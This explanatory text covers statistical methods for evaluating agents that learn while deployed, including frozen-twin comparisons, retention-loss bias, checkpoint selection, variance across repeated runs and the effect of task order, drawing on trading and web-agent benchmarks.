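The benchmark has 1,800 streams, in some of which the agent's own trades move prices. Each stream contains five learning episodes, and an agent makes three rounds of trading decisions per episode. The evaluators test a read-only copy before the first episode and after each one, which gives six checkpoints, K₀ to K₅. The score is the return on the agent's initial wealth after trading costs, with penalties for breaking rules or letting losses run too far. The streams cover six types of market problem, such as persistent trends and sudden price jumps, and there are 600 streams of each kind:

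- **Accumulation:** five episodes of one problem, to test whether the agent learns something that works in new episodes.
- **Interference:** two episodes of one problem and then three of others, to test whether the agent keeps what it learned.
- **Reversal:** three episodes in which a market relationship holds and two in which it has reversed, to test whether the agent revises its rule.

Let Yₖ be the score at checkpoint k. The capability evolution gain is the gain over a frozen twin, here called the baseline:

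CEGₖ = E[Yₖ(updating) − Yₖ(baseline)]

The state-use effect compares the updating agent with itself when its learned memory or skills are switched off for the test:

SUEₖ = E[Yₖ(updating) − Yₖ(state off)]

For interference streams, retention loss is any drop between K₂, when the agent has just learned the problem, and K₅, after the three distractions. Improvements count as zero:

L = max(0, Y₂ − Y₅)

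The evaluators then subtract the baseline's average loss:

ΔRL = E[L(updating)] − E[L(baseline)]

They do the same for the worst 10% of losses. The table gives the main results for the nine methods, averaged over paths and episodes. The scores appear to be percentage points of return. Positive numbers are good in the first three columns and negative numbers are good in the last two.

| Method | Gain, similar episodes | Gain, shifted episodes | Effect of learned state | Net retention loss | Net loss, worst 10% |
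|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history in context | 0.540 | −0.061 | 0.160 | −0.685 | −5.505 |
| Reflection | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.015 | −0.360 | −2.597 |
| Single-evidence memory | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.208 | −0.312 | −2.270 |
| Consolidated memory | −0.036 | 0.062 | 0.127 | −0.255 | −2.010 |
| SkillOpt | 0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 | 0.528 | 5.204 |
| SkillBoost | 1.597 | 0.537 | 1.238 | −0.207 | −1.662 |
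| SkillX | 0.252 | −0.091 | 0.089 | −0.662 | −5.105 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.822 | 0.293 | 0.450 | −0.476 | −3.143 |
| SkillGrad | 0.555 | −0.383 | 0.005 | −0.219 | −2.112 |

Seven methods beat the baseline on new episodes similar to those they had learned from. Four of the seven fell below it when the evaluators changed how market data was presented or how opponents behaved. SkillBoost, which the evaluators developed, did best in both settings but kept only about a third of its gain after the changes.

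Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. An agent with its learned state switched off should behave much like the baseline because the weights never change, so the state-use effect should roughly match the gain. If similar and shifted episodes count equally, the effect and the gain differ by up to 0.28. SkillOpt's score of −0.273 on shifted episodes is within that range, but SkillBoost's gain on similar episodes is far outside it.

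No method reliably revised its rules after a reversal. Single-evidence memory improved most over the two new episodes, by 0.716 relative to the baseline. But it started 0.628 below the baseline and finished only 0.088 above it, so most of the improvement was recovery from a bad start. None of the revision effects remained statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The results also come from streams of only five episodes, and changing their order could turn a gain into a loss.

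### How an agent that learned nothing can appear to forget

The baseline in EvoPathBench stores nothing, so it has nothing to forget, but it scored lower at K₅ than at K₂ on 23.6% of retests. Its average retention loss was 0.926.

An agent can appear to forget by chance alone. Suppose an unchanging agent scores either 10 or 14 on an episode, with equal probability. Between two tests, its score stays the same half the time, rises by 4 a quarter of the time and falls by 4 a quarter of the time, so the average change is zero. But retention loss counts each fall as 4 and each rise as 0, so the average loss is 1 and the agent appears to forget on 25% of retests.

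The baseline's other figures fit this explanation. Its average change was only −0.082, because rises added 0.844 to the average and falls subtracted 0.926.

Subtracting the twin's loss removes this background. SkillOpt's average loss was 1.454, or 0.528 more than the baseline's. SkillBoost's was 0.719, or 0.207 less. Without the subtraction, both methods would seem to cause forgetting.

The correction works fully only if both agents' scores vary equally by chance. Eight of the nine methods have a negative net loss, meaning that their measured loss was lower than the frozen baseline's. Since the baseline cannot forget, these methods may have improved between the two tests, or their stored rules may have made them more consistent. A consistent agent could forget a little and still have a lower loss than an erratic baseline. The average change avoids this problem because rises and falls cancel.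 It was −0.721 for SkillOpt and +0.863 for SkillBoost. Evaluators can also test each checkpoint several times and average the scores before counting improvements as zero.

Large losses were concentrated in a few runs. SkillOpt's score fell on 20.8% of retests, slightly less often than the baseline's, but its average fall was 5.631, compared with 3.113 for the baseline. The worst tenth of retests account for about 87% of SkillOpt's total loss and about 81% of the baseline's, so most of the concentration is not a result of learning. The two differ more in the size of their worst losses, which averaged 12.666 for SkillOpt and 7.461 for the baseline.

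These figures are approximate. Multiplying the share of retests that showed a fall by the average fall should give the average loss, but for the baseline it gives 0.73, while the reported average loss is 0.926. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Finding out whether a gain is in the weights or the memory

When an agent's weights are fixed, switching off its memory is enough to show whether a gain came from it. If both the weights and the memory have changed, the evaluator can test all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new memory.

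The results for ENGRAM come close to this test. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a searchable memory of past attempts and demonstrations by a stronger model, and trained its weights on the same material. They then tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation:

| | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 57.0% | 82.1% |
| Trained weights | 85.1% | 90.3% |

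Memory alone added 25.1 points and training alone added 28.1. Together they added 33.3, which is 19.9 less than the sum, probably because the model learned many of the same things from both. The 100% maximum also limits the combined gain, since adding both separate gains to the starting score of 57.0 would give 110.2.

There is therefore no single correct way to divide the 33.3 points between the weights and the memory, because training added 28.1 points to an agent without memory but only 8.2 to an agent that already had it. Averaging the two figures credits about 18 points to the weights and 15 to the memory, but the separate figures are more useful for making a decision. An operator who already has the memory and is considering training should expect the 8.2 points.

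The four conditions differ in other ways. The full system decides for each skill whether to use the trained weights, and it scored 87.3% without the check that approves them for use alongside memory. The agent with neither memory nor training used a standard prompting method, so its lower score may be partly due to the prompt. The training examples also included text from the memory, which may put the trained model at a disadvantage without that text. In general, new weights may depend on the memory they were trained with, and old weights may not make good use of notes written for a newer model.

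Yang and colleagues use a similar comparison to decide which records the agent no longer needs. For each skill, they compare the trained model without memory to the original model with memory, and remove the skill's records from the searchable memory if the trained model does well enough. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, this cut the searchable records from 600 to 269 and lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the same number of records at random lowered the score to 67.6, and removing nearly all of them straight after training lowered it to 66.8. The trained weights had therefore replaced some of the memory but not all of it.

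### How often to test

An evaluator who tests only at the end of each training stage will miss a sharp drop and recovery within a stage. De Lange and colleagues found such drops in 2022 by testing image classifiers after every training step. The classifiers learned new categories in stages and kept training on a small sample of old examples. At the start of a new stage, accuracy on old categories collapsed and then partly recovered, a pattern the researchers called the stability gap.

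In one experiment, a network learned 100 categories in 20 stages. Accuracy on an earlier stage's categories could fall by an average of 57 percentage points within ten training steps. The lowest accuracy recorded on each earlier stage averaged 0.5% when the network was tested at every step and 3.6% when it was tested every 1,000 steps. More frequent tests can only lower the recorded minimum, so random variation alone would produce some of that difference, but the sudden drops are far too large to be chance. The drops were also larger when successive stages were less alike.

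Language models show a similar pattern. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports that when models of various sizes continued their training on medical text, their scores on medical tasks first fell and then rose. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect still lacks a proper theoretical explanation.

Performance on old tasks can drop even when an agent still has access to them. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained small networks to balance a pole in three successive tasks, which were the same problem with differently transformed inputs. Although the networks kept practising every earlier task in full, all four learning algorithms showed a sharp drop on old tasks after at least one change of task. The main experiments reset the optimiser state and the stored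 examples at each change, which might have caused the drops, but drops also appeared when both were kept.

None of these experiments tested a language-model agent in use. Whether the drops would matter depends on when people use the agent. Cursor's customers use finished versions of Composer, so a brief drop during training would not affect them. If an agent trains after every task, people could be using it when its performance is lowest.

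Adding a note to a memory involves no gradient steps, so the stability gap in this form does not apply to it. But scores can still fall and recover between updates. In EvoPathBench's reversal streams, SkillOpt's gain over the baseline fell from 0.025 to −0.559 after one new episode, then rose to 0.439 after the next. Testing only before and after these two episodes would have missed the drop and suggested steady improvement, though these changes may be partly noise.

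Testing after every update would take 360,000 test runs for a stream of 1,800 tasks and a held-out test of 200. Pusch and colleagues tested every 15 steps early in each task and every 250 steps later on. Saving a checkpoint usually takes much less compute than testing it, so an evaluator can save many, test a few, and test the ones in between later if two neighbouring scores differ.

### Choosing the best checkpoint afterwards

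Reporting only the highest checkpoint score can overstate how much the agent has learned. Suppose ten checkpoints would each solve 60% of tasks in the long run, and the evaluator tests each on 100 different tasks. The best of the ten will score around 67% on average, by chance. If the evaluator tests the frozen twin only once, the agent will seem to have gained about 7 points without having learned anything. Testing all the checkpoints on the same tasks reduces this error, because they share the same easy and hard questions, but does not remove it.

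Scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) measured these fluctuations over the last fifth of a language model's training and found that combining several checkpoints made performance more stable.

The bias can also affect measures of forgetting. *ReCoLoRA* (2026) describes a standard measure that subtracts the final score from the best earlier one. If an unchanging agent takes a test six times and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the best of the first five scores will on average be nearly 6 points above the last.

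One remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of tasks and report its score on another. Zheng and colleagues do this, choosing with 35 validation tasks and reporting results on 55 similar tasks and 80 from other subjects. With only 35 tasks, the standard error is about 8 points for an agent that solves half of them, so the choice may be poor even though the reported score is fair. Zheng and colleagues also found that the agent could collapse after a good intermediate checkpoint. An operator who kept updating would therefore benefit from the best checkpoint only if they could recognise it at the time.

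Some agents make such choices themselves by writing several candidate updates and keeping the one that does best on past tasks. Lin and colleagues found that going from one candidate to four raised the gain on similar episodes by 0.186 but lowered it on shifted episodes by 1.463. The best candidate improved, but the gap between it and the one the agent chose widened. Performance on past tasks was a poor guide, agreeing with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time.

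## Repeating the run and changing the order of experience

A series of checkpoints records a single run. If an evaluator restores the first checkpoint and repeats the same tasks, the agent may learn different lessons and finish with a different score. Changing the order of the tasks may change the result further. To find out whether a gain would happen again, an evaluator has to repeat the run with the tasks in the same order and in different orders.

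### How identical agents come apart

Turning off the random choice of words removes most of the variation between identical agents. Some remains because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them can depend on what other requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. Training adds more variation because the software usually draws the examples for each batch at random.

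Such an accident affects at most one task for a frozen agent, because the agent starts every task from the same state. An updating agent may store what happened, and the accident then affects every later task in which the agent uses what it stored.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, describe agents using a map website whose route planner sometimes failed to load. One agent had to say whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. It took the coordinates from the page address, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, multiplied by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, and correctly answered yes. It then saved a memory recommending this method as a reliable fallback. Whether an agent adopted this method seemed to depend on luck, but the earlier the formula entered its memory, the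 more often it reappeared in later tasks.

Weight updates can preserve accidents too. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) presents SAG, an agent that fine-tunes its own model after every ten successful tasks. It trains on the actions it took in those tasks, including any lucky guesses. Small differences in the weights can also grow if each round of training starts from the previous round's weights. SAG avoids this by starting every round from the original model, but the lucky guesses stay in the training data.

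### A second updating copy

The difference in scores between an updating agent and its frozen twin includes the effects of chance. To estimate how large these effects are, an evaluator can run a second updating copy from the same starting state on the same experience stream. The two updating copies differ only by chance, so the gap between their scores indicates how much chance alone can change an agent's score.

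In the data-analysis example, the updating agent scored 57.5% and its frozen twin 52.5%. Suppose a second updating copy scores 53.5%. The average gain falls from 5 points to 3, and the 4-point gap between the updating copies suggests that a third might show no gain. Two copies give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary, so more are better. Giving the copies the same random seed doesn't remove this variation, because once their memories differ, their prompts differ, and the same random numbers produce different words.

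Running the frozen twin more than once is also useful. Ye and colleagues ran an agent with no memory three times on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. The agent passed 65.4% of the tasks at least once and 43.3% all three times, so it passed 22.1% in some runs but not others. On average, two runs gave different results on about 15% of tasks, although nothing had changed between them. An evaluator comparing an updating agent with its twin should therefore expect many tasks that only the updating agent solved, even if it has learned nothing. The evidence of learning is how far these outnumber the tasks that only the twin solved.

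### Comparing the copies task by task

Giving both copies the same tasks reduces the effect of chance, because they tend to find the same tasks easy or hard. Let σ_U and σ_F be the standard deviations of the updating and frozen copies' scores across tasks, ρ the correlation between the two sets of scores, and n the number of tasks. The standard error of the average gain is

√[(σ_U² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Uσ_F) / n]

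Suppose both copies pass about half of 200 tasks, so that each standard deviation is 0.5, and the correlation between their results is 0.5. The standard error of the difference in their pass rates is √[(0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25) / 200] = 0.035, or 3.5 points. If the copies had attempted different tasks, the correlation would be zero and the standard error would be 5 points. Reducing it to 3.5 points without pairing would take twice as many tasks.

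Counting disagreements gives the same answer. With these figures, the copies disagree on a quarter of the 200 tasks, or 50. If neither copy is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so the difference in tasks passed has a standard error of √50, or about 7 tasks (3.5 points). A 5-point gain is a difference of 10 tasks, for example 30 that only the updating agent passed and 20 that only the twin passed. This is 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

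The 10-point gain on the second hundred requests is better evidence. The standard error for 100 tasks is 5 points, so the gain is two standard errors. An evaluator who chose that half because its gap looked large should be more cautious, since the largest of several gaps is probably partly luck.

The correlation varies between benchmarks. The WebArena results imply a correlation of about 0.7 between two runs of the agent with no memory, which would reduce the standard error in the 200-task example to 2.7 points. An updating agent's results will probably correlate less with its twin's, particularly late in the stream, because learning changes which tasks it can do.

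### Why more tasks can't replace more runs

A standard error computed over tasks covers chance variation in which tasks came up and how each copy answered, but not in what the agent learned. Chance events early in a run affect the scores on all later tasks, so those scores tend to be too high or too low together. Testing on more tasks does not average this out.

Suppose an evaluator runs an updating agent several times and gives each final state a held-out test. The true ability of the final states varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a test of 200 tasks adds random error of 2.5 points. The table shows the standard error of the average score for three designs:

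| Design | Total test tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 200 test tasks | 200 | 3.9 |
| One run, 800 test tasks | 800 | 3.3 |
| Four runs, 200 test tasks each | 800 | 2.0 |

Increasing the test for a single run from 200 tasks to 800 reduces the error only a little, because the 3 points of error from learning remain. Splitting the 800 tasks evenly across four runs halves the original error but requires three more learning runs.

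Lin and colleagues measured how much results vary by chance after learning has stopped. They took one finished checkpoint of SkillBoost, which stores written skills and doesn't change the model's weights, and ran it 50 times on each of two trading episodes. On an episode similar to those it had learned from, it beat the baseline by 0.817 on average but still lost in 7 of the 50 runs. On an episode with changed conditions, it lost in 48 of the 50, by 1.860 on average. Any single run on the first episode could have been misleading, but 50 runs give a precise average for each episode. However, all the runs used the same checkpoint, and learning again from the start might have produced better or worse skills.

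The kind of luck that matters depends on the decision. An operator with one agent in use wants to know whether that agent is better than its twin, and can test this directly. A researcher recommending an update method, or an operator about to start a new agent, needs to know how much the outcome varies between runs.

### Does memory increase the spread between runs?

Ye and colleagues tried to measure this for two memory methods. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) summarises successful attempts as short workflows and puts all of them in the agent's prompt. ReasoningBank writes up to three lessons from each attempt, including failures, and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task. The model was GPT-5-mini with fixed weights, and the part of the system that wrote the memories received the true result of every attempt. Besides WebArena, the tests used 910 tasks from VisualWebArena, which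 requires the agent to interpret images, and 267 from SCUBA, which covers customer-management software.

The three benchmarks cover 12 domains, such as shopping and maps. Ye and colleagues ran each method and the no-memory agent three times and compared the standard deviations of their scores in each domain. Memory increased the standard deviation in 17 of 24 comparisons, and by more than half in 11 of those. On 180 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. On the 109 map tasks, ReasoningBank's standard deviation was 3.9 points, three times that of the no-memory agent. Ye and colleagues suggest that the haversine formula, which appeared in the map tasks, contributed to this increase.

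However, three runs give a very imprecise estimate of spread. If memory had no effect and scores followed a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation would still rise by more than half in about 31% of comparisons, or 7 out of 24. Ye and colleagues found 11, which is more, but not overwhelmingly so. In a further three runs of ReasoningBank and the no-memory agent on WebArena, ReasoningBank had the larger spread in five of the six domains, which supports the finding.

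Memory increased the spread less consistently in other tests. The 17 out of 24 applies only to the benchmarks' default task order. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in WebArena and VisualWebArena, memory increased the spread in 17 of 36 comparisons, about what chance would produce. With two other models, ReasoningBank increased it in 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 comparisons. A third memory system, which writes its notes to files, increased it in 10 of 16 comparisons on a set of office tasks. On the file-storage tasks in that set, the gap between one model's best and worst runs grew from 4.7 points to 14.1. Memory can clearly make some runs diverge more, but these results do not establish that it usually does.

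Even if memory adds nothing to the spread between runs, its gains are hard to measure because they are often no larger than that spread. In the default order, ReasoningBank beat the no-memory agent on WebArena by an average of 1.5 points over three runs. A difference that large would occur by chance 23% of the time. With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and the probability was 7%. This suggests a real gain, but an evaluator who ran each agent only once could have found almost anything from a clear gain to a small loss.

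A full WebArena run with GPT-5-mini cost about $25, so repeating it is affordable. Runs that update the model's weights, such as those with self-rewarded exploration, can cost much more.

### Why the order of updates matters

Even without randomness, an agent can end up in different states if the same experiences come in a different order. Suppose its state is a single number, starting at 0, and each update moves the number halfway towards a target. With a target of 1 and then −1, the number goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. With the targets reversed, it goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The updates do not commute, meaning that swapping them changes the result.

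The effect of order grows with the size of the steps. If each update moves the number a fraction η of the way to its target, swapping targets a and b changes the final result by η²(a − b). With η = 0.5, the two orders end 0.5 apart. With η = 0.01, they end only 0.0002 apart, although each update still moves the number by about 0.01. Small gradient steps on a model's weights behave similarly, so swapping two neighbouring steps usually makes little difference. But moving a whole group of tasks from the beginning of a long stream to the end swaps a great many steps.

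Memory updates can be more abrupt. In one system tested by Lin and colleagues, a new trading rule replaces an old one if it recommends a different strategy for the same conditions, so the order in which the system learns the rules determines which one it keeps. SkillOpt keeps a revised skill document only if it scores higher than the current one on practice cases. A revision that would have passed this test early on can therefore fail it later, after other revisions have raised the score to beat.

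Some update rules give the same result in any order. *Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records how often each written skill succeeds and leaves the model's weights fixed. After S successes in n attempts, it estimates the skill's success rate as (S + 1)/(n + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from reaching 0% or 100% after a single attempt. Four successes and three failures give 5/9, or 56%, in whatever order they occurred.

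But the agent also acts on its estimate along the way. For example, it retires a skill that has failed at least three times and has an estimated success rate below 45%. If the three failures come first, the estimate falls to 20% and the agent retires the skill, so the four successes may never happen. If the successes come first, the estimate never falls below about 56% and the agent keeps the skill. Wu and colleagues point out that the order of tasks can change which evidence the agent collects, even though the rule for adding up the evidence ignores order.

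Their own test found little difference. They gave the agent 80 tasks in the original order and again in a different one, starting each time with no record of its skills. It solved 68 tasks the first time and 67 the second. An effect would have been hard to detect, though, because the agent solved all 40 tasks in two of the three benchmarks under both orders. An agent without skill evolution had already solved 63 of the 80, leaving few tasks on which updates could make a difference. The agent may also have solved different tasks under each order despite the similar totals.

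### Shuffled web tasks

Ye and colleagues found much larger effects when they shuffled the web tasks. The default order in these benchmarks follows the task numbers, and the early tasks tend to be easier. In two of the three sequences they plotted, the no-memory agent passed about 75% of tasks at the start and less than 40% after task 150. Ye and colleagues suggest that the benchmark writers may have started with simple tasks and worked up to hard ones.

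They created two random orders and ran each method three times in each. The no-memory agent's score does not depend on the order, so one figure serves for all three. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, AWM | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
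| VisualWebArena, AWM | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the default order but lost an average of 4.5 in the shuffled ones. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The disagreements between runs of the no-memory agent imply that its score on the full benchmark varies by only about 1 point from run to run, or about half a point when averaged over three runs. Both shuffles also lowered the score for both methods.

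Shopping and GitLab tasks account for more than four-fifths of ReasoningBank's drop from the default order to each shuffle. On GitLab, it scored 59.3% in the default order, 5.4 points above the no-memory agent, but about 46% in each shuffle, roughly 8 points below the no-memory agent. On forum tasks, its shuffled scores were close to both its default score and the no-memory agent's score.

The results were different on VisualWebArena, where AWM lost about 2 points after shuffling but ReasoningBank did slightly better than in the default order. A method's sensitivity to order can therefore vary between benchmarks, so testing on one benchmark is not enough to rule it out.

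Two other models showed the same pattern on WebArena, though less strongly. With GPT-OSS-120B, ReasoningBank scored 40.5% in the default order and 37.0% after shuffling, compared with 40.6% without memory. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding scores were 51.0%, 48.0% and 49.0%. Shuffling lowered the scores by 3 to 3.5 points. The 1-point gap between Gemini's shuffled and no-memory scores could be due to chance.

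Ye and colleagues read some of the memories to see what had gone wrong. In many of them, the agent advised itself to do things it could not do, such as using a programming interface when it worked through a browser, or asking the user for confirmation when nobody was there to reply. Ambiguous tasks caused other mistakes. When a user on a shopping site asked for something to relieve jaw grinding, the agent was supposed to find a mouth guard. One agent gave medical advice instead, failed, and concluded that it should gather more details about the patient next time.

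To test whether better information would help, the researchers gave the component that writes memories the scoring criteria and any errors from the website, and told it which actions were impossible. This raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in the first shuffle and 1.1 in the second, and left its score in the default order about the same. Both shuffled scores were still below 54.8%, the score without memory. Bad memories therefore explain some of the loss, but most of it remains unexplained. An agent that starts with easy tasks may fill its memory with methods that work, while one that starts with hard tasks may fill it with guesses about why it failed. The experiments did not test this directly, as they could have by running the tasks from hardest to easiest.

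### Tests with smaller or less consistent effects

In *EASE*, Xiong and Tan (2026) found that changing the order of tasks made almost no difference to an agent's success rate. EASE uses one model to do the tasks and another, called a curator, to add, rewrite and delete written skills between tasks. Xiong and Tan trained the curator beforehand, and neither model's weights changed during the tests. They gave the system the same 120 household tasks in six different orders, starting each time with no written skills. The success rate ranged from 54.2% to 57.5%, a difference of four tasks.

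That is no more than chance would produce. If EASE's runs disagree about as often as those of the no-memory agent on WebArena, its score on 120 tasks should vary with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points even when the order stays the same. The standard deviation across the six orders was 1.3 points. The updates did improve performance, since the same model scored 55.0% with EASE and 39.6% without memory on the full benchmark of 134 tasks. The two scoring methods differ slightly, but no order came close to eliminating a gain of that size.

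Several things could explain why EASE was more stable than ReasoningBank was on WebArena. EASE's curator can delete a skill that causes trouble, and it was trained on streams of tasks in random order, which would favour habits that work in any order. The household tasks also fall into only six categories, so an agent soon meets every kind of task whatever the order. Without a test of both methods on the same tasks, we can't tell which explanation matters most.

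Lin and colleagues found the opposite extreme in EvoPathBench, their trading benchmark. They gave three memory or skill methods the same five learning episodes in the original order, in reverse and in one other order. Everything else stayed the same, including the held-out tests and random seeds. The table shows each method's gain over the frozen baseline after the fifth episode:

| Order | Consolidated memory | SkillOpt | SkillBoost |
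|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.479 | **5.615** | −0.205 |
| Reversed | 2.355 | −3.852 | **5.887** |
| Other order | **2.355** | 0.906 | 0.616 |
| Average | 1.730 | 0.890 | 2.100 |

A different method performed best in each order. SkillOpt went from the largest gain in the original order to a large loss in reverse, while SkillBoost went from a small loss to the largest gain. SkillOpt also accepted four revisions to its skills in the original order, three in reverse and two in the third order. Consolidated memory's results varied least. It activates a trading rule only after two episodes have supported it, which may make it less dependent on which episode came first.

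These figures show how misleading a single short stream can be, but they don't overturn the benchmark's main rankings, which average over many streams. The averages in the table are also unreliable. With only three orders, their standard errors are about 1.9 for SkillBoost and 2.7 for SkillOpt, so the 1.2-point difference between the two methods means little. Lin and colleagues also report only one result for each method and order, so some of the variation may be due to chance rather than order. Fixing the random seeds doesn't prevent this, because changing the order changes the prompts the model receives. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by running each order three times.

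All of these tests involve memories or skills. Weight updates could be more stable if each step is small, or less stable if recent training overwrites what the model learned earlier. SAG starts each round of fine-tuning from the original model, which should make order matter less because the new weights depend on the whole collection of past successes rather than a chain of earlier versions. Order can still affect which tasks end up in that collection, since SAG might fail a task early that it would have solved later.

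A rising success rate does not prove that an agent is learning, either. SAG's rose from 71% in the early part of a 134-task stream to 83% in the late part. If the early, middle and late parts were equally long, each had about 45 tasks, and the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the rise could be due to chance. The late tasks may also have been easier. Running the stream in other orders would help separate learning from task difficulty, because a gain from learning should stay with the late positions, while a gain from easier tasks should move with those tasks.

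### The average order and the order that occurred

In Ye and colleagues' results for ReasoningBank on WebArena, the best estimate of memory's effect is a gain of 1.5 points in the default order, but a loss of 4.5 points when averaged over two random orders. Both estimates can be correct, because the first is for one particular order and the second is an average across random orders.

Let G(o) be the expected gain from updates when tasks arrive in order o. An operator who wants to know whether updates helped an agent over the past month needs G(o) for the order that actually occurred. Running that order several times reduces the error from chance, but results from other orders don't belong in the average. An operator about to deploy an agent doesn't know what order its tasks will come in, so the average of G(o) over plausible orders is more useful. The spread of G(o) also matters, because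 a method with a good average may do badly in some orders.

The two questions call for different experiments. Suppose the true gain varies between orders with a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance adds 2 points to each run. With 12 runs, an evaluator who wants the average over orders could divide them up in several ways:

| Design | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|
| 12 orders, one run each | 1.0 |
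| 6 orders, two runs each | 1.4 |
| 3 orders, four runs each | 1.8 |

These figures ignore error in the frozen twin's score, which is the same for every design. Using a new order for every run gives the most precise average but mixes the effects of order and chance. This happens in CL-Bench, where the order of problems varies from run to run. Running each order twice makes the average somewhat less precise but lets the evaluator separate the two effects. Order matters if the two runs in each order agree closely while different orders give different results. If runs in the same order differ as much as runs in different orders, the variation is probably chance.

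Random shuffles may not represent real use well either. A person tends to work on one project for a while, so related tasks arrive close together, whereas a shuffle scatters them. An agent might learn more from ten similar tasks in a row, or it might become too specialised. Xiong and Tan similarly note of their six orders that real streams can mix subjects and difficulty in ways that are hard to model. An evaluator with logs from many users could take the pattern of projects from those logs and shuffle whole projects, keeping the tasks within each one in sequence.

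### Which orders are legitimate

An average over orders is meaningful only if the tasks could have arrived in those orders. The most obvious problem is that some tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, a user can't ask the data-analysis agent to correct a chart before asking for the chart. The evaluator can group each request with its follow-ups, in their original order, and reorder only the groups. If most of the stream consists of long chains of follow-ups, there may be few realistic orders left.

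Reordering must also keep changes in the world in place. In EvoPathBench's reversal streams, a market relationship holds for three episodes and is then reversed for two. Only 12 of the 120 possible orders keep the three old episodes before the two new ones. In the other 108, the relationship would switch back and forth or change in the wrong direction, and the test would no longer measure whether an agent can abandon an outdated rule. The same applies when an agent works with a database whose tables are renamed halfway through. An evaluator can shuffle the questions separately before and after the renaming, but moving a question from one side to the other creates a different history.

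In all the reordering tests above, the agent attempted the tasks afresh in each order, so its actions and results fitted what it knew at the time. Replaying a log in a new order is different, because the agent took the logged actions while learning in the original order. Park and colleagues report that SAG asked for advice an average of 2.85 times per task early in its stream and 1.10 times late in it, as it learned to act alone. Reversing its log would show an agent that began skilled and confident and gradually needed more help, which is an unlikely history for an agent that learns from experience as SAG did.

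A reversed log can still help test an update rule. If two copies learn from the same records in opposite orders and end up with similar scores, the rule is fairly insensitive to order. But the difference between their scores does not estimate what would have happened if the tasks had arrived in reverse, because the agent would have acted differently from the start. It might have solved the late tasks less often and the early ones more often, and the records would have contained different mistakes and feedback. In real use, some requests would also have been different.

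## When the agent's actions change what it experiences next

An agent's influence on its own experience also makes it harder to compare the agent with its frozen twin. If the two copies act differently, they may encounter different observations, environments and tasks. A difference between their scores can then reflect what each copy encountered as well as how well it performed.

### Three ways that actions shape experience

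An agent's actions affect what it observes during a task, what state it leaves its environment in, and which tasks it receives later. The data-analysis agent sees a table's contents only if it queries the table. If it renames a column, the new name will still be there the next day. If its forecasts are good, users may ask for more of them.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, call such effects action-induced non-stationarity. They distinguish these effects from changes that happen whatever the agent does, such as the seasons or new regulations. Their main example is the system that matches drivers with passengers at the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021, Lyft began using a version that learns while in use. Each match moves a driver to another part of the city, which changes the matches available next. The system also faces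 changes it doesn't cause, such as higher demand around concerts and sports events.

| What the agent's actions change | Example | How an evaluator can keep it the same for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Observations during a task | Results of the queries it chose to run | Only by ignoring what the agent does |
| The environment afterwards | Edited files, renamed tables | Restore the environment before each task |
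| Later tasks | Follow-up requests, customers who return | Use a fixed task list |

A fixed task list controls only which tasks arrive. Suppose the list contains ten jobs on one code repository. If one copy of the agent keeps the code tidy and the other leaves it messy, they will face different versions of the tenth job. Restoring the original files before each job prevents this, but it also hides the benefit of tidy work.

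The comparison should usually include differences in what the updating agent and its frozen twin observe, because choosing where to look is part of the skill. In CL-Bench's database task, for example, an agent scores higher by finding the answer in fewer queries. Exploration can also help later, if the updating agent remembers the contents of a table that its twin never opened.

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how far agents' experience can diverge even when the world is identical. Its agents have fixed weights and work through several weeks of recorded news, market prices and social media posts. The recording plays out the same way whatever an agent does, but the agent decides when to wake up and what to read. In one task, the agent has to send an alert before a prediction market price moves. On two browser tasks, agents that set their own sleep times sometimes skipped whole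 days without doing anything useful.

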